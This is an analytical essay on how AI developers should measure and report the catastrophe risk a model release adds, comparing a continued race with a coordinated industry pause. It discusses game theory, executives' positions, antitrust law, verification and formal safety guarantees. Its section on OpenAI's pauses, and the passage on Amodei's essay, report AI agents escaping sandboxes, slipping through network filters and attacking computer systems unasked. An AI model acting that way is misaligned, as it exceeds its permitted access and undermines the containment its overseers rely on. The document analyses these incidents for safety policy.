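Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's rewritten policy, argued in February 2026 that the race to powerful AI is not really a coordination problem. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see another company's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

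If those companies see an opportunity in somebody else's pause, they could still be in a prisoner's dilemma. The argument goes beyond a prisoner's dilemma if they would also prefer a race to a pause that binds everybody. A challenger might have that preference because a pause would keep it in second place. In this table, the leader has assurance-game preferences and its score is listed first.

| Leader and challenger | Challenger pauses | Challenger races |
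|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 4, 1 | 0, 4 |
| **Leader races** | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |

The challenger gets 2 if both companies race and only 1 if both pause, so it would refuse even an agreement that was certain to hold. Neither trust nor enforcement between the two companies would therefore produce a pause. Someone would have to compensate the challenger, or a government would have to compel it. The challenger's scores also depend on how dangerous it believes the race is, and a bad enough scare could make it prefer a joint pause to a race.

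Karnofsky also thought that stopping alone could backfire. Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, but nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped once it could no longer show that its models were safe might stop years before it could convince anyone else of the danger. In the political climate of February 2026, Karnofsky expected such a company to look deluded while its competitors found it easier to raise money and recruit. On this view, stopping alone could even make a coordinated pause less likely.

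Karnofsky didn't rule out a unilateral pause in other circumstances, and added that he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause or slowdown looked like an alternative. A company that followed this advice would base its decision on whether a pause or slowdown was attainable. But "looked like an alternative" doesn't specify how likely the alternative must be, so a company that wants to continue can always find it unconvincing. Under the 4 percent rule, the company at least has to name a figure that others can dispute.

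Critics replied that Karnofsky was treating political will as something outside developers' control, when developers help to create it by telling the public whether a pause is possible and desirable. One thought that Anthropic should be loudly calling for a pause. Amodei, by contrast, had earlier described stopping or even substantially slowing the technology as "fundamentally untenable", on the grounds that authoritarian countries would carry on. Another critic argued that caution depends on how a company behaves, so a careful developer stops being careful if it matches a reckless rival's pace. A third doubted that a company could persuade others to adopt safety standards it didn't follow itself.

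Karnofsky argued that public support for slowing AI had fallen well short of what people hoped for in 2023, and that this counted even more heavily against campaigns for an immediate pause. He works for Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but he was right that no government was close to imposing a pause.

Seven months later, the heads of several leading companies were publicly asking for a slower pace, so the climate was less fixed than it had seemed. The critics can point to how quickly other executives endorsed Amodei's September essay. But Amodei says he wrote it because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Neither reason was a campaign by developers. Developers can spread alarm through public statements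 once there is a reason for it, but it is less clear that they could have created the same alarm in February.

### Anthropic's offer and the answers to it

In its June essay on AI systems that build their successors, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down, or stop for a time, if the other leading developers did so too and outsiders could check that they had. Felstead was struck that a market leader would say this about its most lucrative products. The statement is a forecast rather than a promise, and it depends on Anthropic's demanding conditions for a meaningful pause. Quartz (2026) reported that the company didn't offer to stop alone, because that would only change who was in the lead.

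In *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, Nolan (2026) thought the other companies were unlikely to agree to a pause. Three of the main laboratories were expected to go public soon. Anthropic, valued at $965 billion, had filed confidential paperwork to do so the week before, and some observers suspected it of stirring up excitement about its products. It would be hard to tell whether an offer to pause was sincere until a rival accepted it.

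Amodei rejected a pause in November, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe the technology could not be built safely. His position is consistent with the June essay if the June offer covered only a short, temporary halt. But Amodei, who would have to carry out the offer, has since argued against pausing, so an assessor should consider Anthropic more likely to join a slowdown than a complete stop.

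Other companies' leaders gave their views in September, and Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, collected them:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI supported "pacing" but made clear that it doesn't mean stopping. Progress would remain rapid, only slower than it could be. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development "should slow or stop".
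- Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay. He had suggested earlier that competitors should have a week or two to examine each other's new models.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction correct, though the details needed work, and has proposed a standards body paid for by the industry.
- Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but didn't want a handful of companies to control it.
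- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. Each laboratory, he argued, has the responsibility and the incentive to train its own models safely.
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips most of the others use, saw no need for new laws because market forces were already at work.

OpenAI's answer is closest to Anthropic's offer because it at least mentions stopping. Zuckerberg's answer resembles the challenger's position, although the reason he gives is confidence in each company's own safety work rather than a wish to overtake anyone.

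The US government opposed slowing down. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. Later in September, after meeting President Xi Jinping of China, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay there. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, adds that the two presidents had nevertheless agreed to share information about the dangers of AI.

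The White House accord that followed is a weak sign of willingness to pause. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Meta signed two weeks after Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, so it presumably didn't regard the accord as one. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. That would make the audits compulsory, which wouldn't start a pause but would make a later one easier to police.

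This evidence makes it hard to argue that one company's restraint would have given a worldwide halt even a 4 percent chance in 2026. A modest slowdown by four or five American companies looks considerably more likely, but it would lower the risk by less, so its probability has to meet a higher threshold.

The date of the decision matters too. An offer that Anthropic made in June and endorsements that came in September are relevant to judging a release today, but not to judging one from March 2026.

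### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) that only part of the training stopped.

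The second pause followed another escape on 20 September. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Chinese business newspaper, explains that an AI agent doing a search task found a gap in the network filters and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. The company stopped training and evaluating its newest models, stopped all use of them with outside tools, and decided not to restart the training run in question. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services continued as normal. The pause ended on 1 October, according to a post OpenAI published in November.

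Neither 北京商报 nor Condon mentions a rival that stopped because OpenAI had. Anthropic did pause non-essential training around that time, but 北京商报 presents this as a response to Anthropic's own problems. After reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which its models escaped test environments, and it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. Anthropic had seen no need to slow down during OpenAI's August pause, and it imposed its own delays in November without waiting for anyone else.

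This is weak evidence that rivals would refuse a joint pause, because OpenAI hadn't invited them to one. It stopped to repair its own safeguards and, as Condon reports, planned to resume once it was confident in the additional ones, a condition that didn't depend on what its competitors did. A company that wanted to test its rivals' willingness would have to tell them what it was asking for and give them time to answer.

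The pauses are better evidence of how much a developer loses by pausing. Karnofsky had predicted in February that no frontier company would pause alone for a significant time because of a safety policy. Two pauses that lasted less than a month in total, both set off by accidents, don't clearly refute that. But they show that a leading developer can stop for a couple of weeks in the middle of a race without withdrawing its products. A developer that loses so little by pausing alone can be less confident that others will join and still choose to pause. In the assurance game, if its score for pausing while the other races were 0.8 instead of 0, it should pause whenever the other is more than about 17 percent likely to pause too. Companies that don't trust each other could therefore begin with short joint pauses and agree to longer ones if those went well.

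### Antitrust law

Antitrust law may deter companies from agreeing to pause together, even if they want to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, regardless of justification. Agreements to limit output are usually among these. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

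The legal risk depends on how the companies organise the pause. Felstead considers versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which developers pause when a model fails a test. If each laboratory decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract to stop carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each laboratory and the same auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

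The law therefore makes the most useful kind of pause the hardest to arrange. Developers in an assurance game need commitments, inspections and consequences for cheating, but a court would also look for these as proof of an agreement.

A safety argument might not protect companies that coordinate a pause from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about frontier AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government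 doesn't.

The US government could remove much of this obstacle. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and could explain when they would accept a pause. Congress could go further and require developers to stop at specified levels of capability, since companies obeying a law are not conspiring. Felstead sees no sign that Congress will pass such a law soon, and doesn't want a general antitrust exemption, which companies could use as cover for ordinary collusion.

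Antitrust law should therefore lower an assessor's estimate for a private agreement, but not for a pause that governments impose. It also only partly excuses a developer. A company that asked for legal protection and didn't get it has a much better claim that a pause was out of reach than one that never asked.

### Verification and states outside the agreement

Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any agreement on pace. These are outside experts who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. They can report incidents and check the company's training methods as well as its finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Huamani reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting evaluators, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

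Quick detection matters because it limits how far ahead a cheating developer can get. Suppose a developer in the assurance game would learn of a rival's cheating within days and could resume work at once, so that its score for being left behind is 0.5 instead of 0. It should then pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is more than a third, rather than more than half. But evaluators can only inspect companies that let them in, so they could tell OpenAI and Anthropic a good deal about each other but nothing about a secret government project.

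A cruder limit might be easier to check. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, proposes that the United States and China cap the electrical capacity of new data centres, because AI that improves itself would need enormous amounts of additional computing power. Inspectors could spot large new buildings and power lines much more easily than a training run in an existing data centre. But developers could still make progress with the computing power they already have, so the assessor would need to put the risk under this agreement above 5 percent.

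China is the strongest reason to doubt that a worldwide pause was attainable. Amodei wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones while keeping their controls on chip exports, but he concedes that compliance would be hard to verify. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A pause would need a channel like that, but neither government has agreed to slow down. One American company's restraint is unlikely to change Chinese policy.

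States outside the agreement are a bigger obstacle to long pauses than to short ones. If the leading country is four to eight months ahead, as the AI Futures Project estimates, American companies could stop for three months and still be ahead when they resumed, but they couldn't stop for five years. A developer that cites China as the reason for rejecting every kind of pause is therefore overstating its case.

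### How a release changes the odds

The 4 percent threshold is based on the assumption that a pause is impossible once the developer deploys. But a pause might still happen, and deployment might make it more or less likely.

Besides speeding up the race, a release can make stopping harder, because customers come to depend on the product and shareholders expect another one. It may also make the developer's calls for restraint less convincing.

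On the other side, Karnofsky argued that the leader in a race is often the most credible party to offer a draw. Rivals who expect to win have little reason to accept a pause, so a careful developer might make one more likely by staying ahead of them. Amodei sees a tension in Anthropic's strategy, since a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. A release could therefore make a pause more or less likely, and a developer that claims to be improving the odds should be able to name a rival or government that its lead has made more willing to pause.

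Accidents can also make a pause more likely, as the Hugging Face incident seems to have done. An assessor can include this effect but must also include the damage. No developer should plan on an accident having this effect.

To allow for all this, let *h* be the chance of a pause if the developer holds back and *d* the chance if it deploys. If the others pause while the careful system remains in use, the risk is 5.4 percent, as before. Holding back is then safer when:

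**10 − 5h < 9.8 − 4.4d**

or, rearranged, when *h* is greater than 0.04 + 0.88*d*.

| Chance of a pause if the developer deploys | Chance required if it holds back |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4% |
| 5% | 8.4% |
| 10% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 30.4% |

If a pause would still have a 5 percent chance after a release, holding back must raise that chance above 8.4 percent to be justified. A developer should deploy if stopping would make it look foolish and so lower the chance to 3 percent.

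The gap between the two columns narrows as a pause becomes more likely, because the careful system is useful only in a race. Releasing it adds 0.4 points of risk under a pause and removes 0.2 in a race. The release therefore raises the overall risk once the chance of a pause is above one third, even if it has no effect on what the others decide. If the chance is 20 percent and the release doesn't change it, the release lowers the risk by only 0.08 points.

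A developer can propose a pause, wait a few months for an answer, and release its system if the others refuse. Suppose the delay reduces the system's benefit by a tenth, so that a late release lowers the race's risk to 9.82 percent instead of 9.8 percent. If releasing now would rule out a pause, waiting is safer as long as the proposal has more than about a 0.4 percent chance of success. So a developer may have good reason to propose a pause first even if it thinks its rivals will almost certainly refuse.

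## Choosing the baseline for the decision and reporting the result

Releasing the careful system lowers catastrophe risk by 0.2 points compared with the race and raises it by 4.8 points compared with a coordinated pause. Both figures can be correct, so an assessor has to decide which one should guide a particular decision. An assessor can settle many cases by comparing the proposal with an alternative that the decision-maker could choose. For example, the commuter should compare the new car with the train only if there is a station nearby.

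### Options open to whoever decides

A company deciding on one release can hold the system back and ask its rivals to pause, but it can't choose a coordinated pause on its own. Its baseline is what would happen if it held back, which is most likely a continued race, with a small chance of a pause. If that chance is 2 percent, and a release would rule out a pause, the careful system removes 0.1 points instead of 0.2.

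The company's options change when its rivals become more careful. Anthropic's scaling policy covers one such case. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay development and deployment until it does.

Legislators can set rules for every developer in their jurisdiction, so they don't have to assume that those developers will keep racing. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US government, Anthropic (2026) suggests that an agency could block further releases by a developer whose models pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards. The agency would apply the same standard to all equally capable models. Anthropic's own policy allows arguments based on what competitors are doing. This is consistent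 with the framework, because a company usually can't change what its competitors do, as a government can.

A legislature's powers are limited too. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, a report on British AI law. The report concluded that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government accountable to Parliament, and listed the lack of defined risk thresholds as the first of ten gaps. But American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction, so Parliament can't choose a worldwide pause. It can pass a domestic law and press for an international agreement. The committee has asked for evidence on a global convention that Britain might pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

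An assessor can directly compare a British licensing law with British diplomacy for a worldwide pause. Suppose the law would lower the risk posed by the AI race from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Suppose also that the diplomacy would raise the chance of a pause by 3 percentage points, and that a pause would lower the risk by 5 points. The diplomacy would then lower the expected risk by 0.03 × 5, or 0.15 points, slightly more than the law.

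Treaty negotiators for the leading AI states can choose a pause together, so they should compare it with the race. On that comparison, the pause cuts the risk by 5 percentage points. They should also compare it with the next-best agreement. If a treaty that licensed developers would cut the risk to 6 percent with much smaller drawbacks, the pause would cut it by only one more point.

An engineer writing a limit into a safety specification needs a figure that changes with the system's design. A result measured against the pause depends mostly on how the pause would go, so the engineer should compare the system with an otherwise identical world in which it does nothing, or use a fixed cap.

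Applying the principle to blame requires more care. A court can't go back and choose a different release, so the relevant options are those the developer had at the time, given what it knew about its rivals. If developers were willing to coordinate, those options include whatever they could have achieved together. For compensation for the danger the whole group created, however, the difference in danger between the race and the pause can set the size of the fund, and Shapley shares can determine how much each developer pays.

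The principle also does not excuse a developer that helped to rule out a pause by lobbying against it. Its current release may still be the best choice left, but any judgment of its blame should include the lobbying.

The principle applies to choosing between actions, so a regulator who only wants to track a trend can ignore it and use a fixed year such as 2023 as the baseline, even though returning to 2023 is not an option.

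### Should companies always report against a pause?

A critic could object that the race baseline is too lenient because it excuses every racing company at once. Someone who read only the separate assessments of Ash, Birch and Cedar would not learn that the three together added 5 points.

The post *marginal risk is bs* makes a similar complaint about growth over time. If ten companies each raise the risk by a modest-looking 1 percent in a month, the total rises by about 10 percent. The post calls marginal-risk reasoning anti-cooperative because developers should agree not to build systems with unacceptable risks. It criticizes the policy of treating such comparisons as normal more than any one company's decision.

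The companies' reasoning has some precedent. Williams and colleagues mention biosecurity, where the added risk of another laboratory working on a virus may seem low if several already do. But those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight, so someone outside the laboratory monitors the total risk. Frontier AI developers have much less oversight of that kind, which strengthens the case for making them publish the comparison with a pause.

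It doesn't follow that they should act on that comparison alone. If the careful developer withheld its system because of the 4.8 points and the others carried on, the risk would rise from 9.8 percent to 10 percent. A company can publish the pause figure for voters and governments, who can act on it, and still base its own decision on the likely results of holding back. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* similarly recommends that developers make clear which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

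Developers that specified their own pauses could choose terms that suited them, so it would be better for a public body to specify a pause and estimate its risk once, for all developers to use. Each developer would then have to estimate only the effects of its own systems, which it knows most about.

### What a formal guarantee could cover

An engineer might hope to prove that a system respects its limit rather than rely on estimates. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes three components that such a proof needs. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check the system against the specification, and produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that outsiders can audit. The paper proposes that society would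 ideally set the specification's risk criteria by collective deliberation, so people would have to choose a baseline politically before anyone could prove that a system meets it.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple correction for this. If the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a property that the verifier has proved for *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least:

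**(1 − ε)ⁿ**

Suppose an engineer wants to guarantee that a system has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe over ten years. Even with a perfect proof, the chance that the model is wrong would have to be below about 1 in 120 million each month. That might be achievable for a narrow device, such as Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. They accept that nobody can model social phenomena as rigorously as a sensor.

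Certifying a difference is harder still. A verifier of this kind sets an upper bound, *U*, on the risk with the system. To certify the added risk, it also needs a lower bound, *L*, on the risk in the comparison world:

**added risk ≤ U − L**

Using a pause as the baseline would require a proven lower bound, *L*, on the risk of a pause. Suppose a verifier could show that the race with the careful system carries a risk of at most 12 percent and that the pause carries a risk of at least 3 percent. It could then certify that the system adds at most 9 percentage points of risk. Without the second proof, *L* is zero, and the verifier could certify only that the system adds at most 12 points, which is the same as a cap on the total risk.

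Both bounds would require a model of rival companies, of the states inside and outside the treaty, and of the treaty's enforcement, perhaps over decades. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling unpredictable people by listing possible behaviours and proving that the specification holds for each one. An engineer could treat rivals this way. The careful system removes 0.2 points if they race and adds 0.4 if they pause, so a proof covering both cases could certify an increase of at most 0.4 points, provided the rivals behave the same way with and without the release. That condition fails in a comparison with the pause, because the rivals race in one world and stop in the other. The proof would then also have to cover all the damage that their own systems might do.

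A specification's definition of harm can also contain a baseline. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues define harm using a "default utility", a normal level of welfare that depends on the context. Roughly, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one. Here, the chance of avoiding catastrophe can stand in for welfare, with the default set at the pause's 95 percent. Releasing the careful system gives 90.2 percent, which is below the default, but holding it back would give only 90 percent, so the release does no harm. The reckless release does harm because it gives only 89 percent. However, if the model treats the whole industry's conduct as a single event, the alternative to racing is a pause, and the race is harmful even with the careful system in it. Whoever builds the model decides how to treat the industry's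 conduct when choosing the variables, and a reader could easily miss that choice.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on these ideas called Safeguarded AI. Its original aim was to show that AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Dalrymple cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI for this work, because frontier models were gaining the necessary abilities anyway. Dalrymple was then its director. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan as of May 2026, that £18 million moved to verification tools instead and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The first applications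 are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027.

Ammann's example of a specification is an upper bound on the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". If the world model includes rivals who carry on as they would have done, this counterfactual is a race baseline, which suits an engineer. Even a bound of this kind may be a long way off for frontier systems. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that only runtime monitoring had been demonstrated in production. Its guarantees cover one step or a short horizon. Methods for translating ordinary language into formal specifications usually produced correct syntax but often the wrong meaning, so a valid proof could give false assurance.

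Formal proof might contribute more to a pause by helping to enforce it. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a data centre whose management system provably complies with legal caps on computing power. They argue that such proofs would let parties who hardly trust one another check each other's compliance, and that checks of this kind have been essential to several nuclear treaties. Better checks would make a serious breach less likely, and so lower the risk under the pause.

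### A fixed cap on absolute risk

A regulator can avoid choosing a comparison world by capping absolute risk, as other industries do. Such a cap doesn't loosen when a competitor's safety record worsens. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites an American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

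Careless wording can reintroduce the baseline. One of the paper's own examples is a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not increase by more than a set number of percentage points. An increase must be measured from some baseline, so a company could satisfy that rule more easily once its rivals had released dangerous systems.

For some risks, the two approaches give nearly the same result. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) generally measures added risk against a world without language models, but notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. The risk of losing control of advanced AI is zero in a world without it, so the added risk equals the absolute risk. This doesn't hold when the baseline is a pause, because existing models stay in use and new ones may follow when the pause ends.

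A cap doesn't count the risk a system removes by displacing worse products. The careful system's own danger is 0.4 points, so it fails a cap of 0.1 points per system even though it makes the race safer. If the regulator can apply the cap to every developer, this omission hardly matters, because the worse products fail too. If the regulator can apply it only to the careful developer, the cap raises the risk from 9.8 percent to 10 percent. A cap therefore suits a government with wide reach and an engineer working to that government's rules. A company acting alone still has to consider what would happen if it held back.

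Koessler and colleagues don't think a cap on risk should settle decisions by itself yet, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable and a cap gives companies a reason to produce low ones. They recommend that companies use the cap mainly to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then test their models for those capabilities. They think regulators are the most legitimate body to set the acceptable level of risk.

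### Misuses and how to recognise them

Some mistakes with baselines are innocent and others are convenient. Most of them leave traces that a reader can find without redoing the assessment.

- An assessor may change the baseline between drafts. The trace is a result that moves while the estimated risk with the system stays the same. If the reckless system carries an 11 percent risk in both drafts but goes from adding 1 point to removing 1, the comparison world must have become 2 points more dangerous. In the risk-management process that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adapts from an international standard, organisations set their criteria at the planning stage, before they analyse the risk. The baseline belongs there too.
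- A critic may charge one firm with the whole shared difference. To check, apply the same method to every firm and add up the charges. Three developers who each receive a bill for 5 points have paid for 15, although their race added only 5.
- A company may count its rivals' risk as unavoidable without evidence. Its report will contain phrases such as "would happen anyway", but no record of a proposal to those rivals, no answers from them and no data on what customers would otherwise use. An honest version also gives the chance of a pause at which the conclusion would change, about 4 percent for the careful system.
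- An advocate of pausing may assume a perfect pause. The report then has no probability of a breach, or sets it at zero without explanation. In the running example, leaving out breaches lowers the risk during the pause from about 1 percent to 0.2 percent. The total falls from about 5 percent to 4.2, and the careful system appears to add 5.6 points instead of 4.8.
- A regulator may bar the careful developer while the others continue. Here the baseline covers more companies than the decision does: the comparison assumes that everyone stops, but the order binds one firm. The regulator should estimate the risk after its actual order, which in this case is 10 percent, and compare that with 9.8.

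### A completed report

This example is for the careful system, and all its figures and events are invented. The ranges use a fixed 10 percent for the risk of the race without the release. If AI were half or twice as dangerous as assumed, and this changed every estimate by the same factor, all the risk figures in percentage points would halve or double.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether this developer should release the system on 15 January 2027 |
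| Catastrophe and horizon | An event caused by any developer's AI that threatens human survival or destabilises global systems, before January 2047 |
| Added risk against the race | −0.2 points (−0.5 to +0.2). The system's own danger is 0.4 points (0.3 to 0.5), and it displaces 0.6 points of danger from rival products (0.3 to 0.8) |
| Added risk against the pause | +4.8 points (−6.5 to +8.2). The risk under the pause is 5 percent (2 to 16), and most of the uncertainty concerns what happens after it ends |
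| Effect if the others were pausing | +0.4 points (+0.3 to +0.5) |
| Who pauses, and what stops | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations stop training above that level, further training above 10^23, new releases and research on more capable AI. Other internal use continues. The US and China enforce the pause; other states stay outside |
| Start, length and end | Starts on 15 January 2027, with no trigger, and lasts two to ten years. Finished models stay unreleased. A US–Chinese council ends the pause by consensus once independent reviewers accept a safety argument for the next generation; developers then need licences |
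| Compliance | 15 percent chance of a serious breach over ten years |
| Attainability | 1 percent if the developer holds back (0 to 3), and 0.5 percent if it releases. Holding back would need a chance of about 4.4 percent to be safer. In October the developer sent these terms to both governments and its four largest rivals. Neither government replied, two rivals refused, one didn't answer, and one would join if all the others did |
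| Benefits | Against the race, enough to justify 0.3 points of extra risk (0.1 to 0.5). Against the pause, which also delays other developers' products, 2.3 to 8.3 points |
| Recommendation | Release, and review after six months. The benefits and the expected fall in risk both favour it, though the system could turn out to make the race slightly more dangerous |
| What would reverse it | Evidence that the system displaces less than 0.4 points of danger and its benefits don't cover the difference, or a pause that the other developers are ready to join |
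| Use of the pause figure | For governments considering a treaty. About 5 points (−6 to +8) come from the other developers' racing, and this developer can't remove them by withholding the system |
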